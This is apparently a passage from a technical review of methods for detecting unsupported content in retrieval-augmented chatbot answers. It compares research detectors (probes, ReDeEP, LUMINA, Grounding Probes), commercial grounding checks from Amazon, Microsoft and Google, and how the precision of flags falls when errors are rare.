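Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. On these, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Low scores were almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected these errors for their consistency. The more worrying finding is that, across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated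 errors were about as common or slightly more common. Sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models still make.

But different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model can therefore add information that more samples from the first cannot.

### Two extra answers in NeMo Guardrails

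NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding checks to chatbots, includes a smaller version of SelfCheckGPT. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the check generates two extra answers by default, then gives them to a language model as context and prompts it to judge, yes or no, whether the original answer agrees with them. If the model answers no, the library can block the original answer or add a warning. NVIDIA intends this check for questions without supporting documents and provides a separate one that compares answers with retrieved passages.

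If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, a check that uses only two extra answers will miss the error in 64% of cases (0.8²), because both will repeat it. If the model gives a correct answer 80% of the time, at least one extra answer will differ in 36% of cases, and a strict check will flag the original. With 20 samples, about four would differ in either situation. This gives the operator a finer score for setting a threshold, but it still doesn't show which answer is right.

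### Probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state, which encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. A *probe* is a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, that takes these numbers as input. To train one, researchers run a model on answers that people have labeled as right or wrong, save the hidden states, and fit the probe to predict the labels.

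A probe needs no extra answers, so it is much faster than sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two by calculating semantic entropy from sampled answers during training, then fitting a probe to predict it from the hidden states of a single answer.

Probes also do better than sampling on repeated errors. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same question set, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied.

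### Did the answer come from the source or from memory?

A model that answers from documents can draw on them or on what it learned in training. Some detectors try to measure both and treat an answer as suspect if it relies heavily on memory and little on the source:

suspicion = a × reliance on memory − b × reliance on source

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures the model's use of the source and its use of memory in different parts of the network. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them mainly copy. For each head, ReDeEP finds the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention and calculates how similar their hidden states are to that of the word just written. High similarity suggests that the model used the source. Feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP converts the network's state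 before and after such a layer into predictions of the next word. If the prediction changes a lot, the layer has added a lot from memory.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher source scores on supported responses than on unsupported ones. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying the feed-forward layers linked to hallucination affected the model's predictions on supported responses more than the same changes did elsewhere in the network, which suggests that these parts have a causal role. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUROC is between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the model and on whether ReDeEP scores single tokens or longer chunks.

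ReDeEP's users have to select the right heads and layers for every model. LUMINA avoids this by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and measuring how much the predicted probabilities change for each word of the answer. In the free-trial example, the probability of "14" in "the trial lasts 14 days" should drop sharply without the help pages, while that of "priority email support" may hardly change, because many services offer it. LUMINA measures reliance on memory by how late in the network's layers the prediction of the next word stops changing. This measure is less obvious, but it was higher when the models had to answer without documents.

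LUMINA's AUROC on RAGTruth is between 0.745 and 0.857. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, LUMINA beat ReDeEP on three of four models and practically tied with it on the fourth. They examined 40 of LUMINA's mistakes and attributed most of them to wrong labels and poor retrieved documents.

### Why these detectors depend on the model

Most of this research uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer. A company that uses a model through an online service usually receives only text, so it cannot apply such a detector. A company that runs its own model has to refit the detector whenever it switches models, because each model encodes information differently. *CHORD* (2026) demonstrates this with three models of about 8 billion parameters whose hidden states have the same length. Three kinds of probe worked well on the model they were trained on, but their AUROC fell close to 0.5 on the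 hidden states of the other two.

One way around this is to keep the probe on its own model and have that model read answers written by other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) did this with five models, and AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when the text came from a different model. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which used trivia questions, the size of the reading model mattered more than whether it had written the answer. Yeh and colleagues also found that LUMINA can work with a different reader. On responses written by Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B did at least as well as Llama 3 8B itself.

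These results make it doubtful that the detectors pick up something about how the model produced the answer. A model that only reads an answer can't reveal what happened inside the network that wrote it. The hidden states more likely record how well the answer fits the text before it, which any capable model that reads the text can work out.

### Grounding Probes

The most detailed test of a separate reader on RAGTruth is from October 2026. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call the reading model an *observer*. Its weights stay fixed, it generates no text, and the method has four steps:

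1. The observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer in a single pass.
2. Software takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle of the network, for the answer's tokens only, and averages them into one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.
3. It rescales these numbers and reduces them to 512 combinations that preserve most of the variation (principal component analysis).
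4. Logistic regression turns the 512 numbers, x, into a probability that the answer contains unsupported content: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses, which took less than an hour per observer. They then ran the probes and several other detectors on the 2,700 test responses. The F1 scores use a threshold of 0.5.

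| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 0.663 | 0.577 | not comparable |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 ms |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B probe + LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

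The probes rank responses better than LettuceDetect, a token classifier built by two of the same researchers, but have a lower F1 at this threshold. The combination weights the probe's score at 55% and LettuceDetect's at 45%. Combining them helps because they are good at different tasks. On summaries, the probe scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746, while LettuceDetect is slightly better on venue overviews.

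Rathmayr and colleagues gave MiniCheck whole responses, although its developers designed it for single statements, which may partly explain its low score. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, MiniCheck scores 0.831 on individual RAGTruth sentences.

The probes' performance depends heavily on details of the method. In a smaller training experiment, using the hidden state of a single token near the end of the answer, instead of the average, reduced AUROC by 0.100 to 0.123. Using the last layer instead of a middle one reduced it by 0.054 to 0.078. Without the third step, the probes nearly memorized their training data. The largest had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.801 on the test. Stronger penalties on large weights fix this as well as the third step does.

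### Reading the hidden states or just asking

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the four observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. For every observer, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.166 higher on the same model and text. The hidden states apparently contain information about grounding that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

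The size of that gap is uncertain because the experiment used only one prompt and did not adapt it to any of the models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen almost never answered "Yes", and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing, which suggests a poorly suited prompt more than an inability to judge. The observers are also small and old, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe beats a strong current model with a good prompt.

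### What happens when errors are rare

Only about one in ten responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contains unsupported content, a much lower rate than in the whole test set. On these responses, the probe's F1 falls to about 0.40, which could mean, for example, 30% precision and 60% recall. At those rates, the probe would catch 25 of the 42 faulty responses among GPT-4's 450 and raise 59 false alarms. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raises F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

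Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which suits a much higher base rate, and an operator could choose a better one using labeled answers from its own system. But the probe also ranks responses less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's responses and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's. Its average over the six models is 0.857, compared with 0.894 when all responses are pooled. Pooling makes the test easier because a detector can raise its score by distinguishing error-prone models from more accurate ones, even if it can't tell a given model's good responses from its bad ones. For an operator that uses a single model, the lower figures are more relevant, and the GPT-4 figure is probably the closest guide to current models.

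The probe seems to work on models it was not trained on. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of the training data, AUROC on that model's responses changed by about 0.02 at most, but the training and test labels came from the same annotation rules. On HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on answers to questions but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Each probe also works only with the observer it was fitted on, at the same numerical precision. Accidental mismatches in precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

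Two of the paper's statements need correcting. It says that the researchers know of no earlier probe on a separate reading model, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already used one, on Gemma 2 9B, to find content that contradicts or goes beyond a source. It also describes LUMINA's 0.857 as a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses, and so claims no improvement over it. That figure is for Llama 2 13B reading its own responses. On RAGTruth responses by that model, the paper's probe scores clearly higher, at 0.916, though it was trained on thousands of labeled responses and LUMINA needs none.

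### Eighteen signals from a small reader

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, also run the answer through a separate model, but they calculate 18 kinds of signal instead of using the hidden states directly. The most important is how much attention each head gives to the source. Others include how evenly that attention is spread and whether it fades toward the end of the answer. They also use word overlap and the score from Vectara's HHEM checker, so the system is partly a text-based detector. Four combined classifiers turn the signals into a verdict.

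AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837 across seven reading models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The Grounding Probes do better with a much simpler method, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same test responses. Both studies found that the reading model's size makes little difference. Size mattered more for trivia in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, probably because a larger model stores more trivia, while the evidence for a grounded answer is in the text the model is given.

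Singh and colleagues also tested their system on the collection of datasets used for MiniCheck, which they had kept out of training. Balanced accuracy was between 67.1% and 69.9%, five to eight points below MiniCheck's 75.0%. They attribute the gap to document length, since they had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters and the test documents average around 3,000. Detectors trained on RAGTruth outperform others on that dataset but can fall behind them on other data, so an operator should test detectors on its own documents before choosing one.

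The processed data no longer showed which model wrote each response, so the researchers divided the responses into artificial groups. Their scores for individual models are therefore not evidence that the system works equally well on all of them.

### Taking the source away

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* tests an approach that needs no labels to produce its score and uses only word probabilities. A reading model calculates how likely each sentence of the answer is with the source documents and again without them. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is the average difference in log probability:

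gap = (1/n) × Σ [ln p(token | source) − ln p(token | no source)]

If the token "14" has a probability of 0.9 with the help page and 0.1 without it, it contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. If a token in "priority email support" has a probability of 0.30 with the page and 0.25 without it, it contributes only 0.18. A small gap means the source barely raised the sentence's probability, so the detector flags the sentence.

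On RAGTruth sentences, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 with six readers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for the same readers' word probabilities alone. MiniCheck did better at 0.831, as did a 14-billion-parameter judge at 0.853. The judge needs about 47 times as much computation as the method with the smallest reader, while MiniCheck needs only 1.7 times as much. The method therefore makes most sense where no trained checker suits the language or subject, though an operator still needs some labeled answers to set the threshold.

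As with claim scores, a response with one invented sentence can still have a high average gap. In detecting responses with any unsupported sentence, the average gap had an AUROC of 0.736 with the largest reader, and the lowest sentence gap had 0.814.

The method is weakest on short factual answers, where AUROC fell to 0.603. If the reader already knows the answer, removing the source barely changes the answer's probability, so a fully supported sentence looks suspect. An invented sentence on the same topic as the documents can also go undetected, because the source makes the sentence's words more likely. A version with additional measurements detected contradictions about as well as baseless additions, with AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.770, even though contradictions often reuse the source's words.

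Those additional measurements come from removing one passage at a time. The passage whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most is probably the one that supports it, so a reviewer can check that passage first. Three people checked 120 supported sentences and found that the selected passage fully or partly supported 82.5% of them. However, if two passages contain the same fact, removing either one barely changes the sentence's probability, because the fact is still in the other.

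## How do the commercial cloud services run the check?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell groundedness checks through their cloud services. As in most of the research, these checks look for content in an answer that the source documents do not support. An operator sends the answer and the documents and receives a score or a verdict, so it doesn't have to train or run its own detector. Amazon also sells a different kind of check, Automated Reasoning, which compares an answer with formal rules that the operator prepares in advance.

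### Amazon Bedrock's two scores

Bedrock is Amazon's service for building applications on language models, and its Guardrails feature checks the models' inputs and outputs. Amazon added *contextual grounding* checks to Guardrails in July 2024, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024). At the same time, it introduced a way to run Guardrails on text from any model, including models Amazon doesn't host.

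The check needs the source, the question and the answer. AWS limits the source to 100,000 characters, the question to 1,000 and the answer to 5,000, which is about 800 words of English. If the operator sends several passages, the service evaluates them together. This should help with claims that need two passages, like the free trial's seven-day extension. (By default, Bedrock's other filters skip the text that the operator marks as source.)

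Bedrock returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. The operator sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. AWS doesn't accept 1, because it would block everything. If both minimums are 0.7, an answer that scores 0.95 for grounding and 0.60 for relevance fails. Bedrock then either replaces the answer with a preset message or delivers it and reports the failure, depending on the operator's settings.

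The earlier free-trial answer would probably score high for relevance and low for grounding. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists what the result gives for each check, which is the type, the score, the threshold, the action taken and whether the answer failed. The result does not mark the unsupported words.

### The Classic and Standard tiers

Bedrock has two versions of the grounding check, which score the same answer differently. In the Classic tier, anything the source does not state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Suppose the support chat replies, "Happy to help! The trial lasts 14 days, so if you start on 1 May, it ends on 15 May." If the help pages state only the 14 days, the greeting and the end date both lower the score, although the reply is correct and more useful than the bare number. Zimmerman and colleagues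 had criticized detectors for this problem with greetings, and AWS states that Classic does not support conversational uses.

Standard, the newer tier, accepts reasoning and conversation in answers. It also scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently, and covers many more languages than Classic's English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard where strict grounding blocks too many valid answers. It calls Standard "more robust" but gives no error rates for either tier. A check that accepts inferences will sometimes misjudge which ones are reasonable, so an operator whose chat quotes fees and deadlines might reasonably prefer Classic, despite more false alarms.

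An operator that changes tiers has to retest its thresholds. For example, a company's good answers might score around 0.60 on Classic and its bad ones around 0.30, so it sets the threshold at 0.45. On Standard, the good answers might score 0.90 and the bad ones 0.50. Standard separates the two groups better, but the bad answers now pass the old threshold. The company should run a set of labeled answers through the new tier and choose a new threshold. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational and reasoning uses on Standard.

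The tier can also change by accident. Bedrock uses Classic unless the operator selects Standard, and an update to a guardrail replaces its entire configuration. If an engineer raises a threshold but leaves the tier out of the update, the guardrail goes back to Classic. In the example above, a threshold of 0.7 that worked well on Standard would then block nearly all the good answers.

The Standard tier also requires the operator to let Amazon route requests between its data center regions. It is available for grounding checks in only 11 of the 25 regions where Guardrails offers tiers. In the other 14, a request for it fails with an error.

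### Answers that appear before the check is finished

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the customer the words as the model writes them. Bedrock evaluates relevance chunk by chunk and treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. It therefore can't mark a streamed answer as irrelevant until the last chunk has arrived.

When a model streams its answer, Bedrock has to wait for the full text before it can judge whether the answer is relevant. If a customer asks how long the trial lasts and the model starts explaining refunds, a later paragraph might still address the trial. If none does, Bedrock marks the answer as irrelevant after the customer has already read it. An operator can avoid this by holding back the text until the check is complete, but then the customer waits longer to see any of the answer.

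The same rule makes the relevance check lenient even without streaming. A long reply that covers refunds, billing and password resets will pass if one chunk addresses the question.

### Microsoft's groundedness detection

Microsoft's check is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that also screens for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the operator sends the answer and the source texts, and chooses a task (summarization or question answering) and a domain (medical or generic). For question answering, the operator also sends the question. The task and domain settings adjust how sensitive the detector is.

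The service has two modes. Non-Reasoning mode is fast and returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded". Reasoning mode is slower and explains which segments are ungrounded and why. Microsoft recommends Non-Reasoning mode for live applications and Reasoning mode for development and debugging. A support chat that follows this advice won't get explanations, but it could rerun flagged answers in Reasoning mode before an employee looks at them.

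Microsoft's service returns a yes-or-no result, so operators cannot adjust a threshold to trade missed errors against false alarms, as they can on Bedrock. The domain and task settings allow only much cruder adjustment. Microsoft's description doesn't give the type of model used or its accuracy, so operators have to measure the accuracy on their own answers.

Each of Microsoft's four sample requests contains one detail that the source contradicts, such as the name Kevin for a patient listed as Jane in the records. None adds information that the source doesn't mention, such as priority email support.

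In another sample, the answer gives the current interest rate as 5%, but the source gives it as 4.5% as of July 2024. The service flags the answer, and it should flag it even if the rate has since risen to 5%. Microsoft advises operators in fields like finance to supply the most recent sources.

Microsoft's service supports only English. It does not reject text in other languages, so a company with a German support chat would get verdicts of unknown quality without any warning. The service can also correct ungrounded text. Microsoft labels this optional feature a preview but gives no release status for detection itself.

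### Google's check grounding service

Google's service returns more detail. It compares an "answer candidate" with a set of reference texts, which Google calls facts. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes the output as a support score from 0 to 1, with citations to the facts that support each claim. According to an older Google Cloud technical reference, a request can include up to 200 facts, and the score rises with the fraction of claims they support.

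The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as ungrounded if the facts support only part of it. The Japanese version of the guide, Google Cloud's *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*, gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975." The whole sentence counts as ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the founders are correct.

This avoids the errors that come from splitting sentences into smaller claims, but it makes the score depend on how the model punctuates. The facts support two of the five claims in the free-trial answer. If the answer puts each claim in its own sentence, the score should be around 0.4. If it joins all five with commas and "and", they count as one claim, which fails, and the score should be close to 0, even though the customer gets the same information.

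Because the score is an average, it can also be high when a long reply contains a single invented fee. An operator that cares about such errors should look for sentences without citations rather than rely on the overall score.

Google designed the service to respond in under 500 milliseconds, so that a chatbot can call it for every answer without a noticeable delay.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

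The grounding services estimate how well a text supports an answer. Automated Reasoning checks use logic to test whether the answer follows from a set of rules. They suit subjects such as employee benefits or mortgage approval, where several conditions together determine the outcome.

The operator first uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters that contains the rules. Language models turn it into variables and logical rules, which Amazon calls a policy. The service then generates a report that scores how completely and accurately the policy represents the document (AWS, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*). Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to see references from the rules and variables back to the original text (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). The operator writes test questions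 and answers, corrects the policy where the tests fail, and attaches an immutable version of it to a guardrail.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into *premises*, which are the facts of the case, and *claims*, which are the statements to check. In an example from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, an employee asks whether they are eligible for parental leave after working full-time for two years, and the chatbot says yes. The translation is:

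premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 24

claim: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

Suppose the company's rule is that employees are eligible if they work full-time and have been there for more than 12 months, and otherwise are not:

eligibleForParentalLeave ↔ (isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12)

A solver, which is software that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, can now test the answer. It assumes the rule and the premises, then adds the statement that the employee is not eligible, which is the opposite of the chatbot's claim. These can't all be true, so the claim follows from the rule and the premises, and the finding is "valid". If the chatbot had said the employee was not eligible, its claim would have contradicted the rule and the premises, and the finding would have been "invalid".

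There are seven possible findings. The examples all use the same rule, except where the table mentions another.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim must be true | Full-time for two years, and the answer is yes |
| Invalid | The claim cannot be true | Full-time for two years, and the answer is no |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Two years, hours not mentioned, and the answer is yes |
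| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other, or the rules do | The employee reports being both full-time and part-time |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree about the meaning | "I've been here since last year" |
| Too complex | The problem exceeds the processing limits | A different rule that involves exponents |
| No translations | Nothing matches the policy's variables | An answer about cafeteria hours |

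"Satisfiable" is probably the most useful of these, because a grounding check has no equivalent. The service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. In the table's example, the two scenarios would show that the answer depends on whether the employee works full-time. The checks never block an answer, so the application has to decide what to do with each finding.

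### What "valid" leaves out

The logic is exact, but language models write the rules and translate the answers, and they can get either wrong. For example, one of the free-trial sentences begins, "Only new users are eligible." If the policy left out the "only" and recorded just that new users who verify their identity are eligible, it would not rule out existing users. The check would then return "satisfiable" instead of "invalid" for an answer that offers the trial extension to an existing user. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the results depend on how well the policy is defined, and introduces automated ways to improve it.

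A "valid" finding also covers only the claims that the service translated. Suppose the chatbot answers, "Yes, you are eligible, and you will get 26 weeks at full pay." If the policy has no variables for the length of leave or the pay, the service checks only eligibility and returns "valid", even if the company pays for only six weeks. The service lists what it could not translate in a separate field, which an operator who reads only the finding will miss. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The service may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

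One request can produce several findings, and AWS recommends acting on the worst. But the sample code in AWS's integration guide ranks "no translations" as better than "valid". An answer with one valid finding and another for content the service couldn't translate would therefore count as valid overall.

The solver also does not check whether the premises are true. If the premise is that an employee has worked there for two years, the finding is still "valid" even if the real figure is eight months. The check uses the fixed version of the policy, not the passages that the search step retrieved, so when the company changes its leave rules, someone has to update that version as well as the document.

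Because of these limits, Automated Reasoning supplements a grounding check more than it replaces one. According to AWS, an operator can combine a grounding check with up to two Automated Reasoning policies in one guardrail. Automated Reasoning could check who is eligible for the free trial, and contextual grounding could check the rest of the answer. But Automated Reasoning supports only US English and does not work with streaming. It also adds a delay that grows with the number of variables in the policy, and Amazon charges for every request, whatever the finding.

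### Checks that never ran

When an application calls a model through Bedrock's two main interfaces, Converse and InvokeModel, it has to tag the text that Automated Reasoning should check. If it sends only plain text, the service skips Automated Reasoning, and the model answers as usual with no error message. The other Guardrails filters may still run, so the guardrail can appear to be working.

The only sign that the check did not run is a value of 0 in the response's usage counter, `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits`. AWS advises operators to confirm that the counter is above 0.

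Unlike the other two interfaces, ApplyGuardrail evaluates everything it receives, tagged or not, and returns an error if there is no answer to check. A team could easily test its policy through ApplyGuardrail, see correct findings, and then launch a chatbot that sends untagged text through Converse. The chatbot's logs would contain no invalid findings, just as they would if it made no mistakes. Operators should therefore record the counter for every answer and set an alarm for zeros.

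### "Up to 99% accuracy"

Amazon made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). A third-party summary, AWS News Feed's *Automated reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives the advertised figure as "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct AI responses", which could describe at least three different measurements. Suppose the check is run on 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong.

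It could mean that the check recognizes 99% of the correct answers, or 891 of the 900. That figure wouldn't measure how many wrong answers the check catches, since software that approved every answer would score 100% without catching any errors.

The 99% figure could also mean that 99% of the answers the check approves are correct. That would be more useful to an operator, but it doesn't include how many answers the check approves. A check that approved only 100 answers, 99 of them correct, would reach 99% and leave the other 801 correct answers unconfirmed.

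Or it could mean that 99% of all verdicts are right, which allows ten mistakes. If the check approved a wrong answer in all ten cases, it would miss a tenth of the errors. This reading also requires deciding how to count findings such as "satisfiable" and "too complex", which are neither approvals nor rejections.

"Up to" makes 99% the best result, and an operator may get much worse results with its own policy. The figure also depends on what the testers counted as a correct response. If they judged only the translated claims, the parental-leave answer with the wrong pay would count as a success. If they judged answers against the extracted rules instead of the original document, a policy that had lost the word "only" would not lower the score.

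An operator can get more useful numbers by running its own labeled answers through the check, including plenty of wrong ones. It should count how many wrong answers come back as "valid", how many correct ones don't, and how often the service leaves part of an answer untranslated.

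## How often are the detectors right in live use?

A detector's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. In a test on RAGTruth, 943 of 2,700 responses (35%) were faulty, meaning they contained something their source documents did not support. The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained caught 740 of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones, so 81% of its flags were right. A support chat with a recent model and good help pages may have a much lower rate of faulty responses.

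The detector's recall is 78.5%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean responses that it flags, is 10.0%. Suppose both rates stay the same on 1,000 answers of which 5% are faulty. The detector catches about 39 of the 50 faulty answers and flags about 95 of the 950 clean ones, so only 39 of its 134 flags, or 29%, are right. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

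precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

The table applies it to 1,000 answers at five base rates.

| Faulty answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |
| 5% | 39 | 95 | 11 | 29% |
| 10% | 78 | 90 | 22 | 47% |
| 25% | 196 | 75 | 54 | 72% |
| 35% | 275 | 65 | 75 | 81% |

The detector is still useful at a base rate of 5%. Only 11 of the 866 answers it passes are faulty, so blocking every flagged answer would cut the share of faulty answers that customers see from 5% to 1.2%. This would block 95 good answers along with 39 faulty ones. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

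All of this assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the live system as on RAGTruth, which they may not be. Recall will drop if the new model's errors are harder to spot, and longer documents can raise the false-alarm rate.

### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Several companies have compared commercial detectors, including some they sell. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on PlaceboBench, the company's own pharmaceutical dataset. The dataset has 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers. Seven language models answered each question from European Medicines Agency documents, and people marked the unsupported spans in the resulting 483 answers.

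Six of the tools classified between 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) and 62.3% (Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails) of the answers correctly. RAGAS, an open-source tool that used GPT-5.2 as its judge here, scored 62.0%. Blue Guardrails' own tool scored 94.4%.

Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time. About 45% of the answers are therefore faulty, so software that never flagged anything would be right about 55% of the time. HHEM's accuracy was slightly below that 55%, and Bedrock's was only seven points above it. The accuracy figures may be a little unfair to the tools that return a score, because Blue Guardrails set their thresholds to maximize F1. With a weak detector, that can mean flagging nearly everything, which pulls accuracy down toward 45%.

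The 94.4% is hard to interpret because the same company built the dataset and the winning tool. The tool also located unsupported claims with an F1 of 92.3%, while Azure, Google and MiniCheck scored 22% to 24%. RAGTruth's two trained annotators agreed on only 78.8% of spans. A tool that matches the labels more closely than people usually match each other probably follows the same rules as the annotators. The other tools may lose points for following different rules, although that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

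*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them faulty. The researchers work at Quotient AI, whose own detector ranked first. The last two columns below are calculated from each detector's precision and recall in that test, and show the expected results for 1,000 answers if 5% were faulty.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarms at 5% | Precision at 5% |
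|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 82.1% | 76.4% | 93.2% | about 270 | 15% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B | 80.8% | 74.4% | 94.4% | about 310 | 13% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 80.8% | 75.4% | 91.9% | about 280 | 14% |
| RAGAS | 78.7% | 71.9% | 95.0% | about 350 | 12% |
| Azure | 78.4% | 78.1% | 79.5% | about 210 | 16% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.9% | 71.5% | 83.6% | about 320 | 12% |
| Google Vertex AI | 72.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% | about 430 | 10% |

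Azure ranks fifth in accuracy but has the fewest false alarms, so its flags would be the most reliable when errors are rare. It would miss about 10 of the 50 errors, though, compared with three for Quotient's tool. Azure could not process 304 of the longest examples, which probably helped its score. All seven detectors would raise many more false alarms than correct flags.

These false-alarm figures are rough because of how the researchers built the dataset. They converted existing datasets and made many of the faulty examples themselves, for instance by pairing a summary with an unrelated document. They also added ten irrelevant passages to each supported example but none to the faulty ones. The extra text may have caused false alarms, and a detector could have learned to treat longer sources as a sign of a supported answer.

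MiniCheck and Azure both scored about 80% on HalluMix but no more than 62.3% on PlaceboBench. This may be partly because artificial errors are easier to catch than errors models make on their own. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter detector separately for each of several datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering data, where the errors occurred naturally.

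In *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, Ermut tested three other products on 100 answers to factual questions. Half the answers were faulty, and two of the products were right about 90% of the time. With only 100 answers, the margin of error is about six points either way. Like HalluMix, the test is little help in estimating precision when errors are rare.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks two of the company's own tools highest and describes Google's and Azure's as less accurate. Blue Guardrails and Quotient AI also ranked their own products first, so buyers have reason to be cautious about all three companies' rankings. Sardana (2025) compared five kinds of detector across six RAG applications and found that some caught incorrect answers with consistently high precision and recall. The study's code is in a repository belonging to Cleanlab, which makes one of the detectors.

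Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks define errors similarly, measure them in the same units and contain similar examples. PlaceboBench and HalluMix both score whole answers, but they define errors differently and contain different kinds of examples.

### What better labels do to a detector's recall

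Researchers have twice relabeled RAGTruth's test responses to add errors the original annotators missed. *RAGTruth++*, from Blue Guardrails, covers 408 responses. *RAGTruth-Enhance*, by Yu and colleagues, covers 2,675 and accompanies their detector, RT4CHART.

RT4CHART checks each claim twice. It first divides the source into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and has a language model decide whether each window supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction in any window outweighs support in another. Without a contradiction, support from one window is enough.

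The model then checks the claim again, this time against the entire source, in case the evidence is spread out. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt gives that window as a place to start. In the free-trial example, with windows of only two sentences, the model found support in this second check for the seven-day extension that no single window contained.

The table shows how RT4CHART and three older methods scored on the new labels. Yu and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT to use the source documents.

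| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

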